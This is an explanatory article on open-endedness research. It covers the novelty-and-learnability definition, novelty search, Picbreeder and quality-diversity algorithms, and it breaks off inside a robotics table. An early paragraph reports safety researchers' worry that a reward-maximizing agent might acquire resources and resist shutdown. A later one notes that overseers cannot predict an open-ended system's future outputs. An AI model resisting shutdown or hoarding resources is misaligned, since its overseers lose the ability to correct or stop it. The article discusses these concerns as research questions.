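# Open-endedness research and its conflict with satiable, bounded agents

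## What does it mean for a process to be open-ended?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new things without arriving at a final result. Biological evolution is the standard example. Over roughly four billion years it has produced bacteria, trees, birds and people, and it shows no clear sign of having finished. Human science and technology also seem to be open-ended. Open-endedness researchers try to build this property into computer programs. Their work began in artificial life, a field that studies human-made lifelike systems, and has since moved into machine learning. Some of the leading researchers there regard open-ended processes as a route to general artificial intelligence, or as a necessary part of it.

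An agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. An objective is the result that a designer wants from an agent or a search, usually a quantity to raise or lower, such as the distance a robot walks. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the objective is expressed as a reward, a number that the agent receives after it acts and learns to increase. An evolutionary algorithm works on many candidates at once, called the population, such as a few hundred control programs for the walking robot. It tests each candidate, copies the more successful ones with small random changes, drops the rest and repeats.

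An agent that always prefers more reward never has a reason to stop. Some safety researchers worry that a capable one would keep acquiring resources and resist shutdown to gain slightly more reward, so they would prefer a satiable agent, which stops seeking more once it has enough. This preference seems to conflict with the goal of open-endedness researchers, who want processes that never finish.

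### Origins in artificial life

The term "open-ended" is older than the field of open-endedness research. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace its use for intelligent machines to a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader. Reader argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks because they can learn, and that a machine would also have to learn to keep resembling them.

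The technical problem arose in the artificial worlds of the 1990s. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1992, the creatures are short programs in a computer's memory that compete for processor time. Avida, a later world by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, allots processor time according to a score for the computations each creature can perform. Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida in 2003 to show that complex behaviours can evolve from simpler ones. Researchers hoped to see an explosion of complexity in such worlds, like the burst of new animal groups in the Cambrian period. Most evolutionary algorithms instead settled into a fixed state or a cycle.

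Mark Bedau introduced a way of grading these worlds in 1992. His activity statistics track how long genes persist in a population, on the assumption that a gene must be useful if selection has not removed it. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) could name only one world that had reached the top grade, "unbounded": Geb, a two-dimensional grid world by Alastair Channon. They also reported a dispute over whether Bedau's assumption holds. Geb earned the top grade even though anyone watching it could see that little of interest happened beyond creatures learning to chase each other or to grow faster.

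That last observation comes from Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), whose essay *Open-endedness*, written for the technology publisher O'Reilly, presented the problem to machine learning researchers as a grand challenge on a par with artificial intelligence. They argued that evolution on Earth resembles a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature. A machine learning run ends with one solution or a handful, and even evolutionary algorithms tend to converge or get stuck within days. They were optimistic because a process that generates things may be simpler to write down than the things themselves, so a programmer might be able to write an open-ended algorithm without being able to design a brain. They offered no such algorithm and admitted that nobody had one.

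The essay deliberately left the definition loose. Its authors suspected that what counts as innovation depends partly on the observer. Gears on a bicycle, for example, count as an invention only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. They warned against arguing endlessly over words, and pointed out that research on intelligence had advanced without an agreed measure of intelligence. The argument continued anyway. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, and found that very few tried to define it.

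### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the most precise definition so far, based on what an observer can and cannot predict about a process. The process, called a system S, produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be anything, such as an aircraft design, a program, or an agent at some stage of its training. An observer, O, maintains a statistical model of the sequence. Having seen the artifacts up to time t, the observer uses the model to predict the artifact at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) is larger when that prediction is worse, and E denotes the average over any randomness in the system.

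The system displays novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any moment t, for every artifact the process produces after t, there is a later one that the observer would predict even less well.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The learnability condition requires that an observer predict any given artifact better after seeing more of what came before it. The novelty condition instead keeps the observer's knowledge fixed and considers artifacts further in the future. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

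Suppose, for example, that the expected loss is T − t, which satisfies both inequalities. An observer who has seen one artifact has an expected loss of 3 on the fourth and 9 on the tenth, and the loss keeps growing for later artifacts. After three artifacts, the loss falls to 1 on the fourth and 7 on the tenth, so seeing more artifacts improves prediction. However, the inequalities set no minimum for how much the loss must increase from one artifact to a later one. An expected loss of 1 − 2^−(T−t), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, also satisfies both, although each artifact far in the future is hardly more surprising than the one before.

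Hughes and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which the system is a research laboratory, the artifacts are its papers and the observer is a student at another laboratory. The laboratory's work is novel because a student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and present-day particle physics far out of reach. The work is also learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student guess what the next one will contain.

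A noisy television shows how the novelty and learnability conditions exclude different things. The example is familiar from research on curious agents, programs that seek out surprise and can therefore get stuck watching random noise. If the television shows uniform static, no two frames are alike, but the observer gradually learns the pixel distribution, so the static is learnable to that extent. Once the observer's model matches the distribution, there is nothing left to learn. The exact pixels remain unpredictable, but the expected loss is the same for every future frame, so the novelty condition fails. If someone instead keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary distribution, each switch may surprise the observer, so novelty can continue indefinitely. But past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not lower the loss and the learnability condition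 fails.

The learnability condition is severe if applied strictly, because the expected loss must fall with every addition to the history. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch a weaker version in which the loss may fail to fall with some small probability δ. They also restate the definition in terms of data compression. Novelty then means that the observer needs ever longer codes to describe new artifacts, and learnability means that a longer history allows a shorter code for the same artifact. They conjecture that the compression version is equivalent to the original under suitable conditions.

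Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents. They infer from the novelty condition that, whatever an overseer knows today, some future artifact will be harder to predict than any examined so far, so a judgment that today's output is safe may not hold for later output.

### Observers and time horizons

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but can't learn from them. An alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace can analyse the designs but finds none of them new. The system is open-ended for an engineering student, who knows enough to learn from the designs but not so much that they are all familiar.

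AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. We can treat the successive versions of its playing strategy as a sequence of artifacts. A strong human player finds these versions surprising and can learn from them. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and measured each version only by how often it won against that play, would never find anything new. Past some point in training, the program's style becomes too strange for an average amateur to learn from. On this account, a process stays open-ended only as long as its observers can learn from it. Novelty and learnability also do not guarantee that the process explores everything. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, so a long series of novel and learnable versions had left a large weakness in place.

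Human observers also forget. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order will keep being surprised for a long time, and each article will help them understand later ones. Eventually their memory fills up and learnability breaks down. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, no matter how many calculus articles they have read. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader eventually understands every article, and novelty runs out instead.

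Cases like these led Hughes and colleagues to add a time horizon, τ, to the definition. A process is infinitely open-ended for an observer if both conditions hold however large τ is. It is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if they hold for all times below τ. Hughes and colleagues put AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, in the finite class with a horizon of about one month of training. Only finite open-endedness can be observed. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* points out that even the biosphere is finite, though it is "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales because the number of possible combinations of genes and forms is so enormous. A claim that a program is open-ended is therefore of little use unless it specifies a horizon. The 2017 essay complained mostly about the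 gap between horizons of days or months and horizons of billions of years.

### Two earlier accounts

Hughes and colleagues built on the 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which includes an observer but no loss. In Sigaud and colleagues' definition, a process is anything that generates tokens over time, and a token may be an observation, a goal, a body plan or something else. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates a token that is new to that observer.

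Suppose an open-ended process has produced N distinct tokens by time t. By definition, it produces a new one at some later time, which brings the total to at least N + 1. The same step can be repeated indefinitely, so the number of distinct tokens grows without bound. A process with a finite set of possible outputs therefore cannot be open-ended, even if it runs forever.

In another respect, the definition is easy to satisfy. Sigaud and colleagues observe that an undemanding observer would count an agent as open-ended if it set itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3. The same goes for a robot that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum but never reach it. They suggest stricter observers who accept only "interestingly new" tokens, or processes that generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind. Measuring prediction error rules out the counting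 agent, because once the observer has worked out the rule "add one", every later goal is perfectly predictable and so no longer novel. The earlier definition also has no counterpart to learnability, so whether television static counts as open-ended depends on what the observer chooses to call new. Sigaud and colleagues also note that an agent can satisfy their definition without getting better at anything.

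The proposal by Soros and Stanley in 2014 is of another kind. It concerns the causes of open-ended evolution, and it consists of four conditions that they believe to be necessary:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test, before they can reproduce, and the test must not be trivial. This keeps the population from sinking into simple behaviour. On Earth the criterion is to grow and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
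2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. A designer who made these choices for them would have to foresee opportunities that do not yet exist.
4. The size and complexity of the individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

Soros and Stanley left open whether the four conditions are sufficient. They excluded any fitness score that ranks individuals against one another, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones. By 2017, Stanley thought a program might not need the third condition if every individual could interact with all the others.

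Soros and Stanley tested the second condition in Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels. Each creature starts at the centre, moves about for at most 200 time steps and has one chance to plant itself. It can plant itself and reproduce only if the colours around it match its body closely enough. Successful planters remain in the world, so their bodies offer new colours for later creatures to match. In the control runs, Soros and Stanley prevented the creatures from sensing each other, which removed those opportunities. They ran each version five times in each of two differently coloured worlds, for 50,000 reproductions a run. Every standard run spread beyond the coloured borders where planting began, and no control run did. They measured the variety of behaviour by the average variance in the creatures' positions along their paths. In one world this was 1,273 in the standard runs and 380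 in the control runs, and in the other it was 1,579 and 625.

The experiment supports the second condition for Chromaria and leaves the other three untested. It is also weaker evidence than the word "necessary" suggests. Creatures that can plant on each other have more places to go, so their paths would spread out whether or not the process was open-ended. And 50,000 reproductions cannot show that the variety would have kept growing.

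Hughes and colleagues see their definition as a generalization that drops the restriction to evolution. They match the minimal criterion to learnability, the second and fourth conditions to novelty, and the third to the rule that the observer may not interfere with the system. The match is loose because the four conditions are instructions for building a system, whereas novelty and learnability describe only its output. A process could in principle meet their definition while breaking all four conditions, which would show that the conditions are not necessary.

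### Whether anyone can measure it

Artificial life researchers still disagree about how to define open-endedness. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, lists open-ended adaptation among the requirements for life and finds that no virtual system yet meets them all. Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses Hintze's 2019 claim that a simple evolving program already satisfies every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that complexity and diversity are what matter and that researchers should define them properly. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes the definition of open-endedness as still debated and calls for robust metrics.

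The sharpest disagreement is about whether such metrics are possible. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because an open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They recommend that researchers focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness, and add measures designed for the particular system as its innovations appear.

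Hughes and colleagues reply that quantification is both possible and important. They say that once the observer is fixed, "open-ended for this observer" is an objective claim that can be studied with theorems or experiments. If the observers are people, an experiment can measure how well they predict the system's next artifacts. A language model could also act as the judge, or a learning algorithm could follow the sequence and record its own errors. They also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree. If every such observer's predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers all computable explanations of the data and favours the shorter ones, then all of them would eventually give the same verdict. They present this as an open question, and since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, it is of little help in assessing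 a real system.

Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness over an infinite future, so testing it directly would take forever. They propose instead to count the new goals an agent discovers over its lifetime and extrapolate the curve. The agent is open-ended if the count keeps climbing, even logarithmically, rather than levelling off. But over a short run, slow logarithmic growth looks much like the approach to a plateau, and somebody must still decide which goals count as new.

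The reply to Stepney and Hickinbotham succeeds in part. An observer that learns is not tied to one model of the system, so it can follow the system into behaviour that nobody anticipated. But the loss stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose it in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because an observer who could choose it afterwards could ignore the real artifacts, invent others that were both novel and learnable, and declare any system open-ended. Part of the original objection therefore still applies, because if a system begins to innovate in a way the loss does not measure, the recorded error stays flat and the system appears to have stalled.

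The loss also determines what makes an artifact interesting, a word that the formal definition does not contain. Hughes and colleagues say explicitly that the interesting features are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. Their research student ignores a paper's font and attends closely to a new method. Under the same definition, a typographer with a different loss might correctly find an open-ended series of typefaces in those papers and no science.

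## Why search for novelty instead of a goal?

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search as a simple way to start an open-ended process in any domain. This evolutionary algorithm copies the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what came before, and ignores whether they are closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley also claimed that it solves some ordinary problems better than an algorithm that selects for closeness to the solution.

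### Deception

Most evolutionary algorithms choose which candidates to copy with a fitness function, a formula that scores how close each candidate is to the objective. This works if the steps that lead to the solution also raise the score, but often they don't. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. Escaping requires pushing the fingers further in first. A search that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject that push.

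Researchers call a problem deceptive if its fitness function leads the search away from the solution in this way. The search usually ends at a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its close variants but does not solve the problem. The discarded push is a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery that makes a later one reachable even though the two are not alike.

Designers had tried to fix this before. Some algorithms make similar candidates compete only with each other, which preserves variety, but the fitness function still guides the search. Other designers set a series of progressively harder tasks. For example, one team first hung a simulated two-legged robot from a string, because a robot that falls over on every attempt gets no credit for moving its legs better. Such a series only works if the designer already knows the stepping stones.

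### How novelty search works

1. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that says what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate and records its descriptor.
3. It compares the descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive, a stored collection of candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest descriptors.
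4. Candidates with a high enough score enter the archive.
5. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce, and the cycle starts again.

If x is the candidate's descriptor and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ).

Suppose k = 3 and the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3. The score is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Neighbours farther away don't affect it. If the robot had stopped in a crowded corner, with three neighbours at distance 0.1, it would have scored 0.1. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 in 2008. In 2011 they squared the distances, which would raise the first score to (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7.

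A behaviour scores lower once the search has found others like it. A walking robot that falls over in a new way gets a high score at first. After the search has found many ways to fall, a robot can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to be much faster than trying every possibility, because many control programs produce the same behaviour. Thousands of programs may drive a robot into the same corner, and novelty search soon stops rewarding them. The researchers also combined it with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks. NEAT starts with very small networks and gradually adds parts, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

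### The maze and the walking robot

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had 400 time steps to travel through a two-dimensional maze. It could sense the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Its fitness was higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line through any walls. Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that led towards the goal. In the harder one, the robot had to move through areas of much lower fitness to reach the goal.

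NEAT was run 40 times on each of two mazes with each of three selection methods: fitness (progress towards the goal), novelty and random. Each run could test up to 250,000 candidates. On the easier maze, selecting for fitness and selecting for novelty both succeeded every time, but novelty needed about 18,000 candidates on average and fitness about 56,000. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty succeeded in 39 runs and fitness in 3, which was no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

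The 2011 paper added a simulated pair of legs that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The network controlling them could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Across 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness. The best walker from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness travelled 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

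These results show that a plausible measure of progress can be worse than none, but not that the goal itself was the problem. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze, and a fitness function that measured distance along the corridors would not have misled the search. Lehman and Stanley answer that a designer can't write the better function without knowing the stepping stones, which may be impossible to work out in advance on ambitious problems.

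The descriptors also contained useful information about the tasks. A robot that reaches the goal has stopped in a new place, so it also scores well on novelty. With the walking robot, once earlier robots have fallen all around the start, new positions are mostly further out, so novelty search indirectly rewarded distance. It also used the robot's position at every second, while the fitness function used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley considered the comparison fair because adding the extra information to the fitness function would have favoured one style of walking. They warned against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

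### The choice of behaviour space

Novelty search still solved the harder maze when Lehman and Stanley greatly changed the size of the behaviour space, the set of all possible descriptors. They were testing the objection that the method only works if somebody chooses a small and suitable space. They made the space much larger by recording the robot's position 200 times in each attempt, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and performance did not drop significantly. They also made it much smaller by dividing the maze into a grid and treating all positions in a square as the same. Even with only 16 squares, the search found solutions, although it needed about three times as many candidates.

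What the descriptor measured mattered more than how many numbers it contained. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when the descriptor was the robot's fitness. That descriptor treats all places at the same distance from the goal as the same behaviour, so after one robot ends in a dead end, a useful position on the other side of the maze may no longer count as new. The test with 400 numbers is less demanding than it sounds, because the numbers describe 200 positions along one path through a walled maze, and those positions depend heavily on each other. Kistemaker and Whiteson thought the critical factors were still poorly understood, so in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* they examined how the behaviour function affects performance.

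A second objection is that a search without direction gets lost when the space of behaviours is very large. This happened when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, so that robots could wander into the empty area outside. A robot could then count as new by stopping at a different point out there, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Lehman and Stanley pointed out that fitness-based search solved it in only 2, so the objective did not help much either. But that comparison doesn't answer the objection, which also matters for computer programs and machine designs because those spaces are unbounded too.

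They suggested adding a minimal criterion, the kind of pass-or-fail test that Soros and Stanley later used in Chromaria. A designer could, for example, disqualify any robot that left the maze. This keeps the search in a useful region, but the designer has to know enough about the task to set the criterion. It also doesn't guarantee that new behaviours will keep appearing. Stanley and colleagues admitted in 2017 that even algorithms designed to diverge soon run out of new things to find.

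### Picbreeder

The idea of searching without a goal owes much to Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students opened in 2007. Visitors see a set of images and choose the ones they like. A network draws each image by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its brightness. The program makes small random changes to the networks behind the chosen images to produce the next set. Users can publish an image, and anyone else can continue evolving it while the site keeps the original.

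*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that after three years, users had published more than 7,500 images, 88.1% of which began from another image on the site. The average image had gone through 151 generations in total, about 20 of them with the user who published it, so users reached images that few would have had the patience to evolve alone.

Images on the site sometimes evolved in unexpected ways. According to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a company profile of Stanley's current research group, he once picked an image that looked like an alien face and saw it turn into a racing car several generations later. The site's best-known image, a skull, had ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. In slides from 2014, Stanley concluded that innovative processes keep a variety of stepping stones regardless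 of where they might lead.

The site's ratings give this some support. Most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, so a process that kept only the favourites would have lost many of them. However, top-rated images had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for images in general. This may be because ratings partly reflect an image's potential. It may also be just because top-rated images got more attention. The site displayed them on its front page, and about four times as many users continued from them, which is roughly the ratio of 0.37 to 0.09.

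Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a Picbreeder image becomes the goal. They tried to re-evolve six images from the site with the same algorithm, replacing the human users with a fitness function that measured similarity to the target. Each run had up to 30,000 generations and a population of 150, ten times the size used on the site.

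| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The successful runs also produced more complicated networks. The original Crescent network had 7 connections, while the new ones averaged 26. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because a similarity score rewards small local corrections, so the network becomes a patchwork instead of capturing the overall structure.

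Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that they used a bad measure of similarity by arguing that a more accurate one would do even worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a measure that is better at recognizing eyes would score them lower. This is a good explanation of the failures, but it goes further than the experiment, which tested only one measure.

The experiment also has no comparison group that searched without a target. Nobody showed that new users, or novelty search, would find the Skull again. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person trying to evolve it from scratch would find the task virtually impossible. The results show that this kind of goal-directed search cannot reliably repeat Picbreeder's discoveries, but undirected search probably can't either. Although Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, its users chose images they liked, so selection in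 every generation depended on human judgments of quality and not on novelty alone.

### The argument against objectives

Stanley and Lehman extended these ideas from algorithms to human ambitions in a 2015 book. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, describe achievement as a search through possibilities, in which a painter discovers a masterpiece among all the images that could exist. Together with their papers, the book makes roughly this argument:

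1. Achieving something means finding it in a space of possibilities.
2. A search can reach a distant point in that space only through stepping stones.
3. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely its stepping stones are to resemble it.
4. Measuring progress towards a goal rewards resemblance to the goal, so it rejects those stepping stones.
5. A search that keeps things because they are new or interesting will keep some of them.

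They conclude that aiming directly for an ambitious objective is a poor way to achieve it. In their 2008 paper, they write, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them."

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "ambitious" means. If an ambitious goal is one whose stepping stones nobody knows, the premise is close to true by definition. If it is just a difficult goal, there are exceptions, such as the Moon landing, which the United States set as a goal in 1961 and achieved in 1969. A defender can reply that the main stepping stones, such as large rockets, already existed in 1961. That is a fair reply, but it means we may learn only afterwards whether planning could reach a goal.

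The fourth premise is true of a simple fitness function but less true of people. Someone who understands a finger trap can push their fingers together to get free, because they see why a step in the wrong direction will help. The argument is strongest against searches that judge each step by immediate progress. It is weaker against planners who understand the problem, although planners are least likely to understand it when the goal is far away.

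*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* supports the argument with examples from natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art, none of which has a single fixed goal. But individual technologists and mathematicians often do have goals. The examples show the value of many people pursuing different things, and each of those people can still have an objective. Even at Lila Sciences, where Stanley and Lehman now apply open-ended search to scientific research, their colleague David D'Ambrosio says that "a grounded goal helps you focus the research".

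Critics can also say that the famous examples were picked after the fact. People remember the alien face because it became a car, and they forget the faces that led to nothing. Picbreeder's statistics have the same bias, since they leave out any series that a user abandoned. Woolley and Stanley answer that the important result was the site's continuing production of recognizable images, not the Skull. Those images included dolphins, planets, butterflies and penguins, and Woolley and Stanley suggest judging algorithms by the variety of their discoveries.

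This is a good defence of Picbreeder as a source of varied images, but it changes the conclusion. A search that often finds something interesting may still never find what its designer wanted. Abandoning the goal helped in the harder maze, where the walls left few other places to go, but it hardly helped once two walls were removed.

### No limit on novelty

Novelty search does not maximize a task objective, but it is still a maximizer, an algorithm that always prefers more of one measured quantity, in this case the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". A candidate with a higher score is always more likely to reproduce, whereas a satiable agent would treat some score as enough.

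The threshold for entering the archive only determines which candidates the search stores, so it isn't such a limit. In 2008 it started at 3.0. If the search tested 2,500 candidates without adding any to the archive, the threshold fell by 5% and the search continued. If it added more than four, the threshold rose by 20%. The candidate with a score of 2 would normally be rejected at first, but after eight reductions the threshold would be just below 2 and a similar candidate could enter.

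Reaching the goal doesn't stop novelty search. Lehman and Stanley note that it could continue indefinitely in a solved maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places, though they admit a human observer would find this underwhelming. Their maze runs ended when a separate check found a robot within five units of the goal, or when they had used up their 250,000 candidates.

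## How does quality-diversity search work?

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that aim to produce a large collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. It grew out of novelty search, which gives a robot as much credit for finding a useless new corner as for finding a useful new place. Quality-diversity search also measures how good each candidate is.

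*Quality Diversity* (2016), a paper from Stanley's research group, formalises this aim. The designer divides the space of behaviours into niches, and the search tries to find the best candidate for each one. All niches count equally, even those where nothing performs well. The designer therefore needs a behaviour descriptor, which determines a candidate's niche, and a quality score, which ranks it against others in that niche. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to visit many places. The descriptor can be the robot's coordinates, and the quality score can be its average speed.

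### Competition among neighbours

*Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) introduced what was probably the first quality-diversity algorithm. It was designed to evolve many kinds of virtual creature in a single run. Each creature was a simulated jointed body controlled by a neural network, and its quality was the distance it travelled. In earlier programs of this sort, a run usually ended with one body plan, because all the creatures competed on the same measure and the body that moved most easily tended to take over the population.

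Novelty search with local competition gives each creature two main scores. The first is the novelty score, based here on the creature's 15 nearest neighbours in a space of body shapes (height, mass and number of active joints). The second is the number of those neighbours that the creature outperforms. A tall, light creature that hops 3 metres and beats 12 of its neighbours therefore gets a higher second score than a stocky one that walks 30 metres but beats only 10 of its own. The algorithm favours creatures that no other creature beats on both scores.

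Lehman and Stanley ran this version and three others 15 times each. Novelty alone typically produced varied bodies that could not move effectively. Novelty combined with ordinary, global competition produced the creatures that travelled furthest, but most runs still converged on one body plan. Local competition covered the space of shapes as well as novelty alone did, and came closest on average to the best known performance for each shape. A typical run with local competition ended with hoppers, crab-like creatures and four-legged walkers in the same population. The best creature from local competition travelled less far than the best from global competition, because a population of fixed size was spread over many niches.

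### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the comparisons between neighbours with a grid. Most later quality-diversity methods share the structure of their algorithm, MAP-Elites, according to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a quality measure and a few descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive.
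2. The algorithm generates some random candidates, tests them and puts each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a copy of the stored candidate with small random changes. It can also combine two stored candidates.
4. It tests the offspring to find its quality and its cell.
5. If that cell is empty, the offspring goes in. If the cell already has an occupant, the better of the two stays and the algorithm discards the other.
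6. The algorithm returns to step 3, and continues until it runs out of time or meets some other stopping condition.

Suppose a designer wants fast robots of various sizes. Dividing height into short, medium and tall, and weight into light, medium and heavy, makes nine cells. Three random designs fill three of them: a short, light robot with a speed of 2, a robot of medium height and weight with a speed of 5, and a tall, heavy one with a speed of 3. Coverage, the fraction of cells that contain a candidate, is 3/9. The QD-score, the sum of the stored candidates' qualities (here, their speeds), is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10.

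| Step | Parent (speed) | Offspring (speed) | Its cell | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 3/9 | 10 |
| 1 | Medium height and weight (5) | Tall, medium weight (1) | Empty | Goes in | 4/9 | 11 |
| 2 | Tall, medium weight (1) | Tall, heavy (6) | Occupant has 3 | Replaces it | 4/9 | 14 |
| 3 | Tall, heavy (6) | Medium height and weight (4) | Occupant has 5 | Discarded | 4/9 | 14 |

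The first offspring was slower than every robot in the archive, but the algorithm kept it because it was the only one of its kind. It then became the parent of the fastest robot. An algorithm that kept only fast robots would have discarded this stepping stone. The third offspring was faster than two of the stored robots, but the algorithm discarded it because its cell already held a faster one.

*GAE* (2026), which applies the method to computer programs, points out that the QD-score can never fall, because a new solution replaces the one in its cell only if it has higher quality. This is true as long as no quality is negative. The score also combines coverage with quality. A QD-score of 12 could come from two robots with a speed of 6 or six with a speed of 2, so coverage is useful alongside it.

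Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with other algorithms on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also found better individual networks, although only the conventional algorithm was designed to look for those. Mouret and Clune then evolved soft-bodied robots, sorted by size and by how much stiff, bone-like material they contained. One run produced robots ranging from a fast one that resembled a rabbit to a slow one that resembled a turtle with a heavy shell. The best robot from MAP-Elites was not significantly faster than the best from the other algorithms. Mouret and Clune described all these results as preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished when they published.

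They also traced the ancestry of the stored networks. Parents were usually close to their offspring on the grid, but whole lineages moved a long way across it. This fits the idea that a solution in one niche can be a stepping stone to a solution in another, though it doesn't prove that the detours were necessary.

The choice of descriptor matters a great deal. *Quality Diversity* tested simulated robots in mazes with several routes to the goal. One descriptor recorded which direction each robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, but a robot can face every combination of directions without making progress through the maze. On the hardest maze, all the algorithms that relied only on this descriptor were worse at reaching the goal than plain selection for fitness. The best results came from algorithms that used the robot's final position, either alone or together with the direction descriptor.

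### Robots that recover from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) is the classic demonstration of how such a collection can be useful. Its six-legged robot could find a new way to walk after being damaged, without identifying what was broken.

The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait. The descriptor was the fraction of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Before the robot went into use, the search tested millions of gaits in a simulator and stored about 13,000, each the fastest found for its cell.

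After an injury, the robot tries a gait that the archive predicts will be fast and measures its actual speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so one failure can rule out many gaits. It chooses the next gait to test by weighing predicted speed against the uncertainty of the prediction. The robot stops once it measures a gait at more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. For example, if the highest prediction is 0.25 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.23 is good enough.

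| Condition | Speed of a standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median speed after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
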